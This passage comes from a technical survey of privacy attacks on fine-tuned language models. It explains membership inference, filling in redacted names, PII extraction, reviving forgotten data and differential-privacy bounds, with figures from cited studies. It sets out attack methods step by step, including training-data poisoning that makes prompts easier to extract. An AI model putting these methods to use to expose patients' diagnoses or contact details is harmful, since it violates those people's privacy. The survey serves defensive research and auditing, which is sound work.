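The reference model is harder to get. The attacker needs hundreds of similar notes, must be certain that the target's note is not among them, and then has to fine-tune a model on them. Two papers from 2026 try to avoid this step. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the original model from before fine-tuning as the reference, which requires no extra training and only two passes per query. That attack tests whole texts. Using the same reference for fragments would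 make the Jane Doe error worse, because the ratio would include every correlation the model learned from the clinic's other patients.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, consider access to the exact base model unrealistic. They instead query the attacked model twice, once about the target and once with a generic prompt such as "The date of birth is", and subtract a candidate's second log-probability from its first. This lowers the scores of candidates that are plausible for anyone, as the Jane Doe problem requires. But the generic prompt leaves out the known facts about the target, so the subtraction can't correct for a link between osteoarthritis and smoking.

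The attack was tested on a Qwen model fine-tuned on medical questions with invented personal data. Given only a name and 50 guesses, the attacker found the correct city for 15.7 percent of people, email address for 15.9 percent and date of birth for 0.2 percent. Some of the correct cities and email addresses could be lucky guesses, since 50 guesses cover many large cities and email addresses often contain the person's name.

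The attacker also needs candidate facts to test. If she suspects a particular condition, she can test that one alone. If she has no suspicion and tries all 1,034 fragments from the medical test on one patient, a 2 percent false-positive rate produces about 21 wrong facts. If five of the fragments are in the patient's note, the best attack in the table, with a true-positive rate of 9.5 percent, finds an average of about 0.5 correct facts.

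### False accusations in a clinic of 10,000 patients

Suppose a clinic has fine-tuned a chatbot on the notes of all its 10,000 patients, and an insurer uses the likelihood ratio attack to check each patient for one condition. Assume the attack works as well as it did for Rosenblatt and colleagues on Qwen, the model on which it worked best.

| Patients who have the condition | False-positive rate | Wrongly accused | Correctly identified | Share of accusations that are right |
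|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 180 | 95 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 450 | 162 | 26% |
| 100 | 2% | 198 | about 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 200 | about 1 | 0.5% |

When one patient in ten has a condition, about a third of the patients the insurer flags for it have it, so a flag is useful information. Nearly every flag is wrong when only one patient in a thousand has the condition, as may be the case for the most stigmatized diagnoses. The insurer could choose a stricter threshold, but the reported results don't cover false-positive rates below 2 percent. If it tried all 1,034 fragments on every patient, it would make over 200,000 false flags.

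Rosenblatt and colleagues argue that an attack with a modest success rate can still do damage at scale, because an attacker can query the model about many people and act only on the strongest scores. The attack can also harm people whose records did not leak. A patient whom an insurer wrongly flags may lose coverage, even though nothing in their note caused it. The false-positive rate in a clinic could also be higher than the measured one, because the wrong candidates for one patient are usually other patients' true conditions, which the model has also processed.

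### Repeated records

The same fact often appears in several notes about a patient. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured how repetition affects what a model reveals by planting email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, then prompting the model with the text just before them. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, returned none of 50 planted secrets when they occurred once in the data, 36 percent of the same secrets when they occurred five times, and 90 percent when they occurred ten times. Other models needed more repetition. Gemma-3-1B, for example, returned almost none at up to ten occurrences.

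Scores based on probabilities only weakly predicted which secrets a model would output. The model's loss on a secret had an AUC of 0.69, and a stronger membership test, from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), reached 0.54, close to chance. So an attacker who reads probabilities and one who reads the chatbot's replies may expose different patients, and a developer who tests for only one kind of leak can miss the other.

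### A test on 27,000 patients

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, ran a larger test that controlled much better for correlation. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for three epochs on 378,035 real notes from 26,948 patients of American family practices. They gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, had it write a note, and used another AI model to judge whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression and abortion.

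The evaluation used 400 patients for each diagnosis, half from the training data and half not. Within each half, about 100 had the diagnosis and 100 did not, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. The table shows the AUC for patients in the training data, averaged over the diagnoses, and how much higher it was than the AUC for the other patients.

| What the attacker knows | AUC, training patients | Gain from training on them |
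|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same and the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, the name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The third row comes closest to fragment inference. Given a name and a list of medications, the attacker did a little better than chance, but it did nearly as well on patients whose notes the model had never processed. This doesn't refute Rosenblatt and colleagues, whose attacker reads probabilities and whose model trained for around ten epochs on fewer than a thousand records. But it suggests that a few medical facts are of little help in recovering one person's record when the model has trained on many thousands of similar people.

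The details in the last row work much better as a prompt, although they contain no medical information. An appointment reminder may list most of them. Each note in the training data also begins with them, so an outsider can put together a nearly exact prefix without the note. With this prompt, 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens copied from the patient's own notes, on average from nearly three different ones. Of the copied tokens, 36 percent were harmless standard phrases, such as lists of normal findings.

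With the same details, every note that disclosed HIV was correct. But almost half of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with about 1 percent of those in the training data, and only about 100 training patients in the test did not have it. With no false positives among 100 people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, about 300 people in a clinic of 10,000 would be wrongly identified as having HIV.

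## Filling in removed names and numbers in fine-tuning text

Organizations often remove names from text about people before sharing it. Suppose a hospital releases a note that reads "On May 23rd, [gap] came in with chest pain". An outsider who can query a language model that the hospital fine-tuned on the original notes can try to use it to fill in the gap. Here the known part y is the exact surrounding text, and the hidden part x is the missing name, address or number. This attacker knows far more than the one Rosenblatt and colleagues assumed, who had only a few facts in no particular order.

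### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three attacks by what the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker has none of the training text and collects whatever personal details the model produces. In reconstruction, the attacker has a passage with the personal details removed and guesses one of them. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that contains the right answer, such as a hospital's patient register.

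Extraction alone can do harm, since a name extracted from a model fine-tuned on cancer patients' notes suggests that the person had cancer. But that leak is marginal memorization and does not link the name to any passage. Reconstruction and inference target that link.

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on three kinds of text: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and online reviews of dentists, psychologists and other health care providers. They assume an attacker who can send any prompt and see the probability of every possible next token.

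### Using the text after the gap

GPT-2, like the models behind today's chatbots, predicts each token from the tokens before it. If the attacker enters the passage up to the gap and lets the model continue, the text after the gap doesn't affect the guess. An earlier attack worked this way. Lukas and colleagues call it TAB, after the key that accepts a predictive keyboard's suggestion. BERT and similar models are trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides.

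A left-to-right model can still use the later text if the attacker puts a candidate into the gap and has the model score the whole passage. With a for the text before the gap and b for the text after it, the passage has the probability

$$P(a, x, b) = P(a)\; P(x \mid a)\; P(b \mid a, x)$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate. The second is the model's guess from the earlier text, and the third measures how well the candidate predicts what follows. By Bayes' rule, the candidate with the highest product is also the most probable one given both sides. The attack has four steps:

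1. If the passage has other gaps, the attacker fills them using a public model of the BERT type.
2. She has the attacked model continue the text before the gap many times, and collects the names in these continuations until she has 64 candidates.
3. She inserts each candidate into the gap and calculates the perplexity of the whole passage. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric average), so a lower value means a more plausible passage.
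4. She picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity.

In the inference attack she already has a list, so she skips step 2.

Suppose the note continues, "She reopened her bakery two weeks later." The table gives invented figures for three candidates. The probability of the later text is tiny for all of them, so the third column shows it relative to its value for John Smith.

| Candidate | Probability from the text before the gap | Relative probability of the text after it | Product | Share of the total |
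|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Smith | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 | 14% |
| Maria Lopez | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | 29% |
| Anna Kowalska | 0.001 | 40 | 0.040 | 57% |

From the earlier text alone, the attacker would choose John Smith, the most common name. The word "she" makes the later text about five times as probable after a woman's name, so Maria Lopez moves ahead of him. Anna Kowalska wins because the model gives the bakery eight times the probability after her name that it does after Maria's. A reference model that never trained on the note would probably give both women only the factor of 5 from the pronoun. Anna's product would then be 0.005, so the guess would be Maria Lopez. The pronoun helps the attacker with any model, but this model learned the link between Anna and the bakery from the note.

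The example assumes that the three names have the same number of tokens. Perplexity averages over tokens, so step 4 favours names with more tokens. If the perplexity is 10, a name with one extra token ties with a shorter name even when the longer name makes the passage ten times less probable.

### What the attack recovered

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The first two columns are for people's names.

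| Fine-tuning text | Continuing the earlier text (TAB) | Scoring 64 sampled candidates | True answer among 100 candidates | True answer among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 5.8 | 18.3 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| Enron emails | 1.8 | 12.7 | 50.5 | 34.1 |
| Health reviews | 0.7 | 1.7 | 28.3 | 15.6 |

Scoring the whole passage tripled the success rate on court cases and multiplied it by seven on emails. An email usually names its recipient near the top, so there is little earlier text to continue from. These figures are historical and help explain how the attack works, but they don't show how much a current model would leak.

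The attack's weak point was finding candidates. When the right name was among the candidates for an email, the attack chose it about 70 percent of the time, which implies that step 2 produced the right name for fewer than one email in five. Step 2 still uses only the earlier text. A patient register or staff list supplies the candidates, which is why the figures in the last two columns are so much higher.

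Lukas and colleagues left out every case that GPT-2 had already solved before fine-tuning. This excludes famous people, but the model could still use what it learned from other court cases, such as which surnames are common in which country, to rule out many of the 100 random candidates. The researchers did not run the attack on held-out passages, so the 70 percent success rate does not measure memorization alone. Two other results suggest that memorization accounts for much of it. Reconstruction succeeded more often on sentences to which the attacked model assigned unusually high probability compared with reference models, and the success rate fell to 8 percent when they fine-tuned with differential privacy.

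They also tried removing the personal details before fine-tuning, which cut reconstruction to zero. But the same software identified both the details to remove and the leaks, so the test could not detect details it had missed. Lukas and colleagues cite recall of 97 percent for names and 80 percent for care unit numbers on clinical text, so some details would remain.

### Recalling a text or knowing a fact

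An attacker who knows a person's name but has no passage from the training data relies on a different ability of the model. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, were the first to distinguish the two abilities. A model recalls a text if some sequence from its training data makes it produce the personal detail that followed. It associates a detail with a person if a prompt written by someone without the training data, usually containing the person's name, makes it produce that detail. Huang and colleagues call the first ability memorization, a narrower use of the word than the counterfactual one.

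They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose pretraining data included the Enron emails, on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. They left out Enron addresses because nearly all follow the pattern first name, dot, last name. When they gave the largest model the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, it produced the right address in 8.8 percent of cases. When they gave it only the name, three of their four prompts produced at most one correct address each. The fourth imitated the header of a forwarded email and produced 40, or 1.24 percent.

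The fourth prompt differed from the third only by a longer header before the name. A model that had linked names to addresses should have done about equally well with both, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly continuing a familiar sequence. For addresses not in the training data, the same prompt produced the correct address 0.19 percent of the time, so most of the 1.24 percent did depend on training.

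If the attacker also knew the domain, such as the person's employer, and gave five examples from it, the model was right 37 percent of the time. A simple rule that copied the usual pattern of addresses, without access to the model, was right 47 percent of the time. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) extended the tests to a model with 20 billion parameters, which correctly predicted about 3 percent of email addresses and 1 percent of phone numbers.

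The attacker in Lukas and colleagues' study has a private training passage because somebody released it with the names removed. Huang and colleagues overlooked this kind of attacker when they considered the risk from recall low in practice. They reasoned that an attacker has no passage to prompt with if the training text is private, and can look up the address herself if it is public.

### What remains when the prompt holds no clue

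Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most apparent leaks of this kind are completions of something already in the prompt. They measure this cue as the length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer. If the prompt contains "janemiller" and the answer is "janemiller82", the cue is 10/12, or 0.83. They recalculate the recovery rate using only cases with a cue below a threshold.

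Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. They took names and the matching email addresses and phone numbers from the public collection of web text on which all three models were trained. In the first test, they gave the model the 100 tokens that precede an address or number. In the second, they gave it only facts about the person, such as the name.

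In the first test, the largest model returned 527 email addresses, 1.08 percent of those tested, and 118 phone numbers, 0.23 percent. The average cue was 0.90 for the recovered email addresses and 0.50 for the others. When the cue was below 0.5, the recovery rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax line that differed by one or two digits.

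When prompted with only facts about a person, the models recovered about 0.05 percent of email addresses and almost no phone numbers. The few phone numbers they recovered were all Russian, and the digits of each appeared in the email address in the prompt. Around 80 percent of the recovered email addresses were at Gmail, mostly in formats built from the person's name. When the cue was strong, the models could also complete addresses that were not in the training data. The probability they gave an address rose with the strength of the cue in much the same way whether or not the address was in the training data.

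Luo and colleagues also asked the models for email addresses without naming anyone. The largest model's 640,000 replies contained 140 real addresses. Eight membership inference attacks on passages with email addresses had AUCs between 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers conclude that earlier studies overstated the risk by counting completed patterns as memorized facts.

### Replies to the cue argument

A strong cue shows that the model could have guessed an answer, but not that it did. Jane Miller's name doesn't reveal the 82 in her address, yet a threshold of 0.5 discards her case along with those that are easy to guess. Training another model without the record directly settles whether the first model guessed.

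Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained GPT-2 Medium on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then trained it further on unrelated text and asked it for 100 of the addresses. It returned 42, while a matched model that had never trained on those 100 pairs returned 13. Patterns in the addresses can account for the 13, and the other 29 came from training on the pairs. This is the best reply to the cue study because it keeps the cues fixed and changes only the training data.

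The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues deliberately trained their model on a few thousand pairs, whereas the multilingual models were trained on a huge collection of web pages that contained each address somewhere. Luo and colleagues say their study does not cover personal data introduced in fine-tuning. Their study also applies less to the reconstruction attack on GPT-2, which removed the other personal details from the passage. This left few characters to copy, although clues such as a person's sex remained.

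Pretrained models can also leak more than a negligible amount without cues. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J 5,000 times with a blank email header, and its replies contained an average of 374 real addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. They cannot rule out that the model wrote a name first and then built the address from it, but they argue that a real person's contact details are exposed either way. If the address follows a simple pattern, though, the attacker could have guessed it without the model, as the rule in Huang and colleagues' test did. The attacker also can't choose whose address a blank header produces.

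### Training on the response only

Fine-tuning data for chatbots usually consist of a prompt and a response. A developer can train the model to predict every token, or only the tokens of the response. With q for the prompt and r for the response, the two losses, which training tries to minimize, are

$$L_{\text{response}} = -\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid q, r_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{all}} = L_{\text{response}} - \sum_s \log p(q_s \mid q_{<s})$$

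With the first loss, the prompt still influences the weights, because the model uses it to predict the response. But training doesn't reward the model for predicting the prompt itself. A patient's name that occurs only in prompts should therefore be harder to extract.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, compared the two losses while trying to extract mathematics and coding questions that other people had contributed as prompts. The attacker saw only the model's text. In some runs, the attacker also poisoned the training data by adding 100 records to about 5,000. Some of the added records asked for a question on a given topic and included one as the response, which taught the model to produce questions on request. The table gives the percentage of training questions that the model reproduced nearly word for word.

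| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All tokens | Response only | All tokens, poisoned | Response only, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51 | 1.84 | 1.19 | 6.48 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36 | 2.31 | 0.93 | 2.77 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00 | 1.90 | 0.61 | 6.07 | 0.77 |

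Training only on the response reduced extraction in every case, by 35 to 68 percent without poisoning. The rate still stayed above the original model's, and the poisoned records still made paraphrased questions easier to extract. The table is only indirect evidence about names, because the questions are not personal data and the attacker was collecting whole questions rather than filling in a missing part.

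This loss does not protect a name in the response. *Unmasking the Secret Code* always trains on the response only and puts the secret there. The results with text matched those with screenshots. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to sort bank customers' queries and to repeat a four-digit reference code. The code's median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances when the code was visible in the prompt, but it reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances when the code was hidden there.

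Fine-tuning a model to summarize conversations is safer for a clinic than training it to state a diagnosis from a patient number, because the model can do the latter only by memorizing diagnoses.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found the same with tasks closer to real records. In one, a model calculated a job applicant's portal number from details in the application, using a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the model learned it within a few epochs and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model instead memorized which portal number went with each applicant's name and application number. They measured memorization with the application removed, comparing the model with a reference model fine-tuned on the other half of the data.

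### Timing, repetition and model size

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also varied the length of training and found that memorization kept rising after the epoch with the lowest validation error, then levelled off after about ten times as many epochs. Stopping at the lowest validation error avoids much of the leak. Early stopping works least well for rare details in otherwise predictable text, as personal data often are, because these details barely affect the average error.

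Their own remedy, which the paper is named after, adds a penalty during training whenever the model assigns a token a much higher probability than the reference model does. It doesn't require a list of sensitive words. On student essays and clinical cases, it reduced memorization to nearly the level of an untrained model, with little loss of usefulness.

The order of the records matters too. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, codes that appeared eight times near the start of training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, while those that appeared eight times near the end reached the maximum of 13.3. When the learning rate shrank during training, early codes were more exposed, at 8.8 bits compared with 1.3 for late ones. Adding other codes to the data also raised a code's exposure, even when it appeared the same number of times. An auditor who plants a few codes can therefore underestimate exposure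 in a dataset that contains more real secrets than planted ones.

The largest study of how repetition affects leakage looked at pretraining data. Makhlouf and colleagues ran 315,000 prompts on seven models and checked the outputs against 86,689 real email addresses. They recovered 0.2 percent of the addresses that occurred once in the training data, 0.7 percent of those that occurred 6 to 13 times, and 26.9 percent of those that occurred 50 times or more. An address in an email signature easily reaches 50, because every reply quotes it again. Lukas and colleagues found a gentler effect in their fine-tuned models, where a detail that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often.

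The evidence on model size is mixed. Makhlouf and colleagues compared four models that differ only in size, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With a blank email header, the models produced 1, 6, 88 and 263 real addresses per 5,000 replies, from smallest to largest. In the reconstruction attack, larger versions of GPT-2 generally leaked more, although the largest leaked less than the second largest on court cases. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training at the lowest validation error. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement. A reconstruction rate includes good guesses, which larger models make more often, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how far the model's scores separate training records from new ones.

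### Old memories after new training

Training a model on new text makes it worse at repeating text it trained on earlier, which a developer might see as privacy protection. Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker can reverse this forgetting without any of the original data.

The model that returned 42 of 100 addresses had trained on unrelated text after it learned the pairs. The attacker used this model to generate email addresses for a list of names, kept the 50 answers to which it gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on these 50 pairs, right or wrong. It then returned 63 of the 100 addresses. The same update left the model that had never trained on the 100 pairs at 13. The fine-tuning therefore brought back information already in the weights and did not just teach the model to guess better.

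The method also worked when all the names in the attacker's list belonged to other people. GPT-2 Medium then returned 57 addresses on average, and none of the 100 correct answers was among those the model had generated. Pairing the prompts with the wrong answers made no difference, but replacing the names with a generic question removed the gain. The update seems to reactivate the task of answering a name with an address more than the memory of any particular person. Across six models from three families, the gain was 6 to 21 addresses per 100.

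The gain shrank sharply when Li and colleagues used random pairings, in which the name gives no hint of the answer. So the method may work mainly when an address is partly predictable and the model needs only a little help to complete it. The method also failed on models from which the researchers had removed the pairs by unlearning. One such model went from 71.0 to 71.3 percent, and another stayed at 32.0 percent.

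### How close these settings come to a commercial service

In a commercial fine-tuning service, a customer uploads prompts and responses, the provider trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer's users receive text. These studies all trained or queried open models instead of attacking such a service, and they reproduce different parts of the commercial setting.

| Study | Where the secret was | What the attacker needs | Match |
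|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | Text used for fine-tuning | The passage and next-token probabilities | Closer to a writing assistant trained on emails |
| *Unmasking the Secret Code* | Fine-tuning responses | The rest of the prompt; probabilities for exposure, only text for recovery | Close in training, but the secrets are artificial |
| Furukawa and Oprea | Fine-tuning prompts | Text, and a way to add training records when poisoning | Close only if the provider trains on users' conversations |
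| Huang, Luo, Makhlouf and their colleagues | Pretraining text | Mostly text | None |
| Li and colleagues | An earlier stage of training | Permission to fine-tune the model, and token probabilities | Closer to a released open model |

The lack of probabilities affects the reconstruction attack most. With text alone, the attacker can sample names for the gap and count how often each appears, but a name with a probability of 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand replies. She also can't calculate how likely the text after the gap is for each candidate name. With a chatbot that follows instructions, she can instead paste in the whole passage, with its gap, and ask for the missing name, so that the later text comes before the answer. But this prompt no longer matches the order in which the model learned the passage. Lukas and colleagues could not test this method because GPT-2 is not trained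 to follow instructions.

The revival attack depends less on probabilities than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues chose the 50 answers at random instead of by probability, recovery still rose from 42 to 53. A customer who can fine-tune a model and read its replies could run this version of the attack. She usually wouldn't have a model trained on somebody else's private records, because each customer normally starts from the provider's general model. The risk would arise if the provider had trained that general model on private conversations, or if a company released a model it had fine-tuned on its own files.

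## What differential privacy guarantees for a hidden attribute

Developers can test a defence such as extraction blocking only against the attacks they know. Differential privacy (DP) sets a limit that holds against every attack on the trained model, including unknown ones. That limit can be tight or too loose to give much protection, depending mainly on the privacy budget ε.

### From the definition to the attacker's odds

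Suppose the attacker knows the rest of a patient's record and every other record in the training data, and the hidden part can only be a or b. When she obtains the trained model w, Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

$$\frac{P(x=a \mid w,y)}{P(x=b \mid w,y)} = \frac{P(w \mid x=a,\,y)}{P(w \mid x=b,\,y)} \cdot \frac{P(x=a \mid y)}{P(x=b \mid y)}$$

The first factor on the right compares two training runs whose data differ in one record. Strict DP, with δ = 0, keeps this factor at or below e^ε, so the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. The same limit holds if she can only query the model, no matter how many queries she sends, because every answer comes from the same weights.

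If she gave the condition a 10 percent chance beforehand, her odds were 1 to 9. With ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of 23 percent. The table shows the highest probability she can reach from three starting probabilities.

| Probability beforehand | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.027% | 23% |

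At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain about any fairly common condition. This is an upper limit, and most trained models would shift the odds much less.

Developers usually train differentially private models with DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates how each record would change the weights, shortens any change longer than a fixed length C, and adds random noise to the sum. The resulting guarantee has a small positive δ.

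### Removing a record or changing a value

The calculation above compares two versions of the same record. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most DP software instead compares training with a record and training without it. Changing a value amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the guarantee can weaken to as much as 2ε. Removing a record shifts DP-SGD's sum by at most C, but replacing it with one that pulls in the opposite direction can shift the sum by 2C. If the software reports ε = 1, the patient's 10 percent can therefore rise to as much as 45 percent, not 23.

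Pradhan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the last layer of an image model on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each test they trained 2,500 models, half with a target record and half with a replacement, and tried to tell from each final model which record it had trained on. When they inserted artificial weight changes that pushed the model in opposite directions, the attack did better than the reported ε allows and came close to the limit for replacements. The attack was weaker when they replaced an actual training record. It then exceeded the reported limit mainly when each training step used a large share of the data, and never did so for a network trained from scratch on shopping records. Two versions of a patient's note that differ in one diagnosis would probably change the model in similar ways, so attacks on real attributes may exceed the reported limit by even less.

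*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes an audit that needs only one training run. For each tested record, an attacker tries to tell the true attribute from a substitute, which can come from a second model that predicts the attribute. The number of times the attacker succeeds gives a lower limit on the real ε. If the second model predicts well, the substitutes follow the same correlations as the true values, so the attacker can't succeed by guessing what is plausible.

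### Limits on memorization

Bombari and colleagues prove that I(W; X | Y), their measure of total memorization, never exceeds ε under strict DP. The same bound holds under selective DP on the hidden part, a weaker condition in which the two datasets may differ only in one person's x.

The proof compares p(w | x, y) with p(w | y), which is the average of p(w | x′, y) over all possible hidden values x′. Under selective DP, each term of that average is at least e^−ε times p(w | x, y), so p(w | x, y) is at most e^ε times p(w | y). The mutual information between w and x given y is the average logarithm of the ratio p(w | x, y) / p(w | y), so it is at most ε.

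Bombari and colleagues also prove that selective DP on the known part alone keeps relational memorization at or below ε:

$$I(X;Y \mid W) - I(X;Y) = I(W;Y \mid X) - I(W;Y)$$

$$\le I(W;Y \mid X) \le \varepsilon$$

The first line holds because this measure is symmetric in the three variables. In the second, dropping I(W; Y) cannot lower the value because mutual information is never negative. The last step applies the earlier theorem with x and y exchanged.

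A developer could therefore protect the names in a phone list and let the model learn the numbers freely. In the earlier example of 1,000 shuffled entries, looking up a name gave an attacker 10 bits of information. With ε = 1, it gives at most 1.44 bits. This makes sense only if the numbers are harmless without the names.

These limits are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no fact contains at most 0.69 nats, and a random seven-digit number contains 16.1. At ε = 8, the theorem limits what a model can reveal to 8 nats. This leaves at least 8.1 nats of uncertainty on average about the seven-digit number, equivalent to choosing among about 3,400 numbers. The theorem doesn't restrict what a model can reveal about a yes-or-no fact at ε = 8 or even at ε = 1, because both limits exceed 0.69 nats. At ε = 1, the odds bound still prevents a guess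 that starts at 50 percent confidence from rising above 73 percent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The odds bound assumes that the attacker knows all the other records. If she doesn't, she can learn from the model how attributes are correlated in the population, and her odds can change by more than e^ε. Suppose she had assumed that 10 percent of people on a certain drug have the condition, then learns from the model that 90 percent do. Her odds for a patient on that drug rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, whatever the value of ε and even if the patient's note was never in the data. DP only ensures that she would have reached nearly the same conclusion without that note.

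DP training did not stop Jayaraman and Evans's white-box attack because DP does not limit how much better an attacker does with the model than without it, which is what they measure. Earlier proofs that DP limits attribute inference bound only how much better an attacker does on training records than on others.

Repeated facts also weaken the guarantee. If a condition appears in five of a patient's notes, the limit for an attack that uses all five is 5ε. At ε = 1, the attacker's odds can then rise by a factor of 148, which can turn a 10 percent suspicion into 94 percent. δ grows by a factor of 86, compared with 5 for ε. The family-practice data in the test by Ronaghi and colleagues contain an average of 14 notes per patient, so ε = 1 per note would come to ε = 14 for an average patient.

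A developer can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record, but this requires more noise. It is often impractical for web text, where facts about one person are scattered over many pages. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, suggest that protecting single documents is more feasible in that case, but the guarantee then covers only the document, not the person.

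### An attacker who knows everything else

Balle and colleagues limit the success of the informed attacker, who has every record except one. Let κ be the success rate of her best guess without the model. Under strict DP, her success rate with the model is at most

$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

For a random seven-digit number at ε = 8, the bound is 0.03 percent. For a yes-or-no fact, κ is at least one half, so the bound reaches 100 percent and rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.69. The bound also covers approximate recovery, where a guess counts if it is close enough to the truth.

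A whole photograph is therefore much harder to recover than a single attribute, because κ is tiny when thousands of values are unknown. Balle and colleagues show that reconstruction stays nearly impossible if ε grows more slowly than the number of values and the attacker starts with little idea of them. In their experiments, DP stopped the reconstruction of training images at values of ε far too large to stop membership inference. They also prove a partial converse, that a training procedure must satisfy DP if it sufficiently resists an attacker who has narrowed the record down to any two candidates. A much weaker guarantee therefore can't protect yes-or-no facts against such an attacker.

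Kulynych and colleagues get tighter limits by using more than a single ε. For each false-positive rate α, let f(α) be the lowest share of training records that any membership test could miss. Then

$$\text{success rate} \le 1 - f(\kappa)$$

No attack can recover the hidden part more often than the best membership test detects training records at a false-positive rate of κ. For the US Census Bureau's 2020 state-level data, released with ε = 10.6, a bound based only on ε and δ allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing. An earlier, more detailed analysis put the worst case at 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues put it at 52.

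The difference is larger for secrets that are hard to guess. For a random four-digit code, ε = 10.6 alone would allow an 80 percent success rate, but the limit is about 1 percent if the curve f has the shape that Gaussian noise produces, with the same 52-point worst case. Kulynych and colleagues also report a gain of less than 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. That figure is less reassuring, because guessing "healthy" for everybody is already right 99.99 percent of the time, which leaves almost no room to improve.

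A tighter analysis also improves accuracy, because it takes less noise to meet the same limit on the attacker's gain. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences, limiting the attacker's worst-case gain to 15 points. The older analysis required so much noise that accuracy was 52 percent, about the same as a coin flip. Their analysis required about 20 percent less noise, and accuracy rose to 70 percent.

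### Leakage and accuracy in fine-tuned language models

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measured what DP achieves in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in four ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefix tuning (which trains only extra inputs that go before the text) and head tuning (which trains only the last layer). The table shows the AUC of their strongest membership inference attack. Without DP, the AUC averaged 0.98 on data unlike the pretraining text and 1.00 on similar data.

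| Method | Unlike pretraining text, ε = 8 | Unlike, ε = 0.1 | Similar to it, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Head tuning | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a real risk, especially for data similar to the pretraining text, and they recommend budgets below 0.1. But some of these scores are too high to come only from leakage of single records. With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, DP limits the average AUC to about 0.55, even if the budget counts only added or removed records. Most of the scores at ε = 0.1 are higher than that, and the score for head tuning on similar data did not fall when the budget became 80 times smaller. Part of the attack's success must have another source, perhaps differences between the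 test groups, the second model that the attack uses for comparison, or an error in the privacy accounting. The scores at ε = 8 may be inflated for the same reason.

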